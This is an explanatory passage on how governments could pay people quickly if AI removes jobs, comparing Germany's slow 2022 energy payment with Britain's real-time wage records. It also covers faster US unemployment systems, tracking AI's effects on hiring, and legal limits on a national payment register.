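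A state that relies on employers to deliver money can be slow to reach people without jobs, as Germany was in 2022. It gave people €300 towards their energy bills but had no register linking residents to bank accounts. Employers paid most workers along with their September wages. Pensioners waited until December, and students, who received €200 through a special website, could not apply nationally until March 2023. If AI had removed a large share of jobs, many more people would have had to wait longer than those paid through employers.

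Britain has an advantage because employers report wages to the tax authority each time they pay staff. In March 2020 the government announced that it would cover most of the wages of workers temporarily sent home, and employers could claim the money a month later. The same records allow officials to adjust Universal Credit every month, and a negative income tax would need something similar. Self-employed people waited longer for their scheme, which used earlier tax returns and left out those who had recently started their businesses.

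Modern unemployment insurance systems could process claims faster, change benefit rates quickly and check identities across American states. Anthropic also wants governments to survey AI use more often and to require AI companies and employers to report AI's effects on their workforces. A small government unit would follow changes in each sector and test whether benefit agencies could cope. Figures on hiring by age and occupation would be especially useful, because AI may keep people from getting a first job long before it causes many layoffs.

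The law that creates a payment register should also restrict who may use it and for what purposes. If the register combined everyone's identity, bank account and earnings, officials could use it to find people who were missing out on support, but also to cut off a critic's income.
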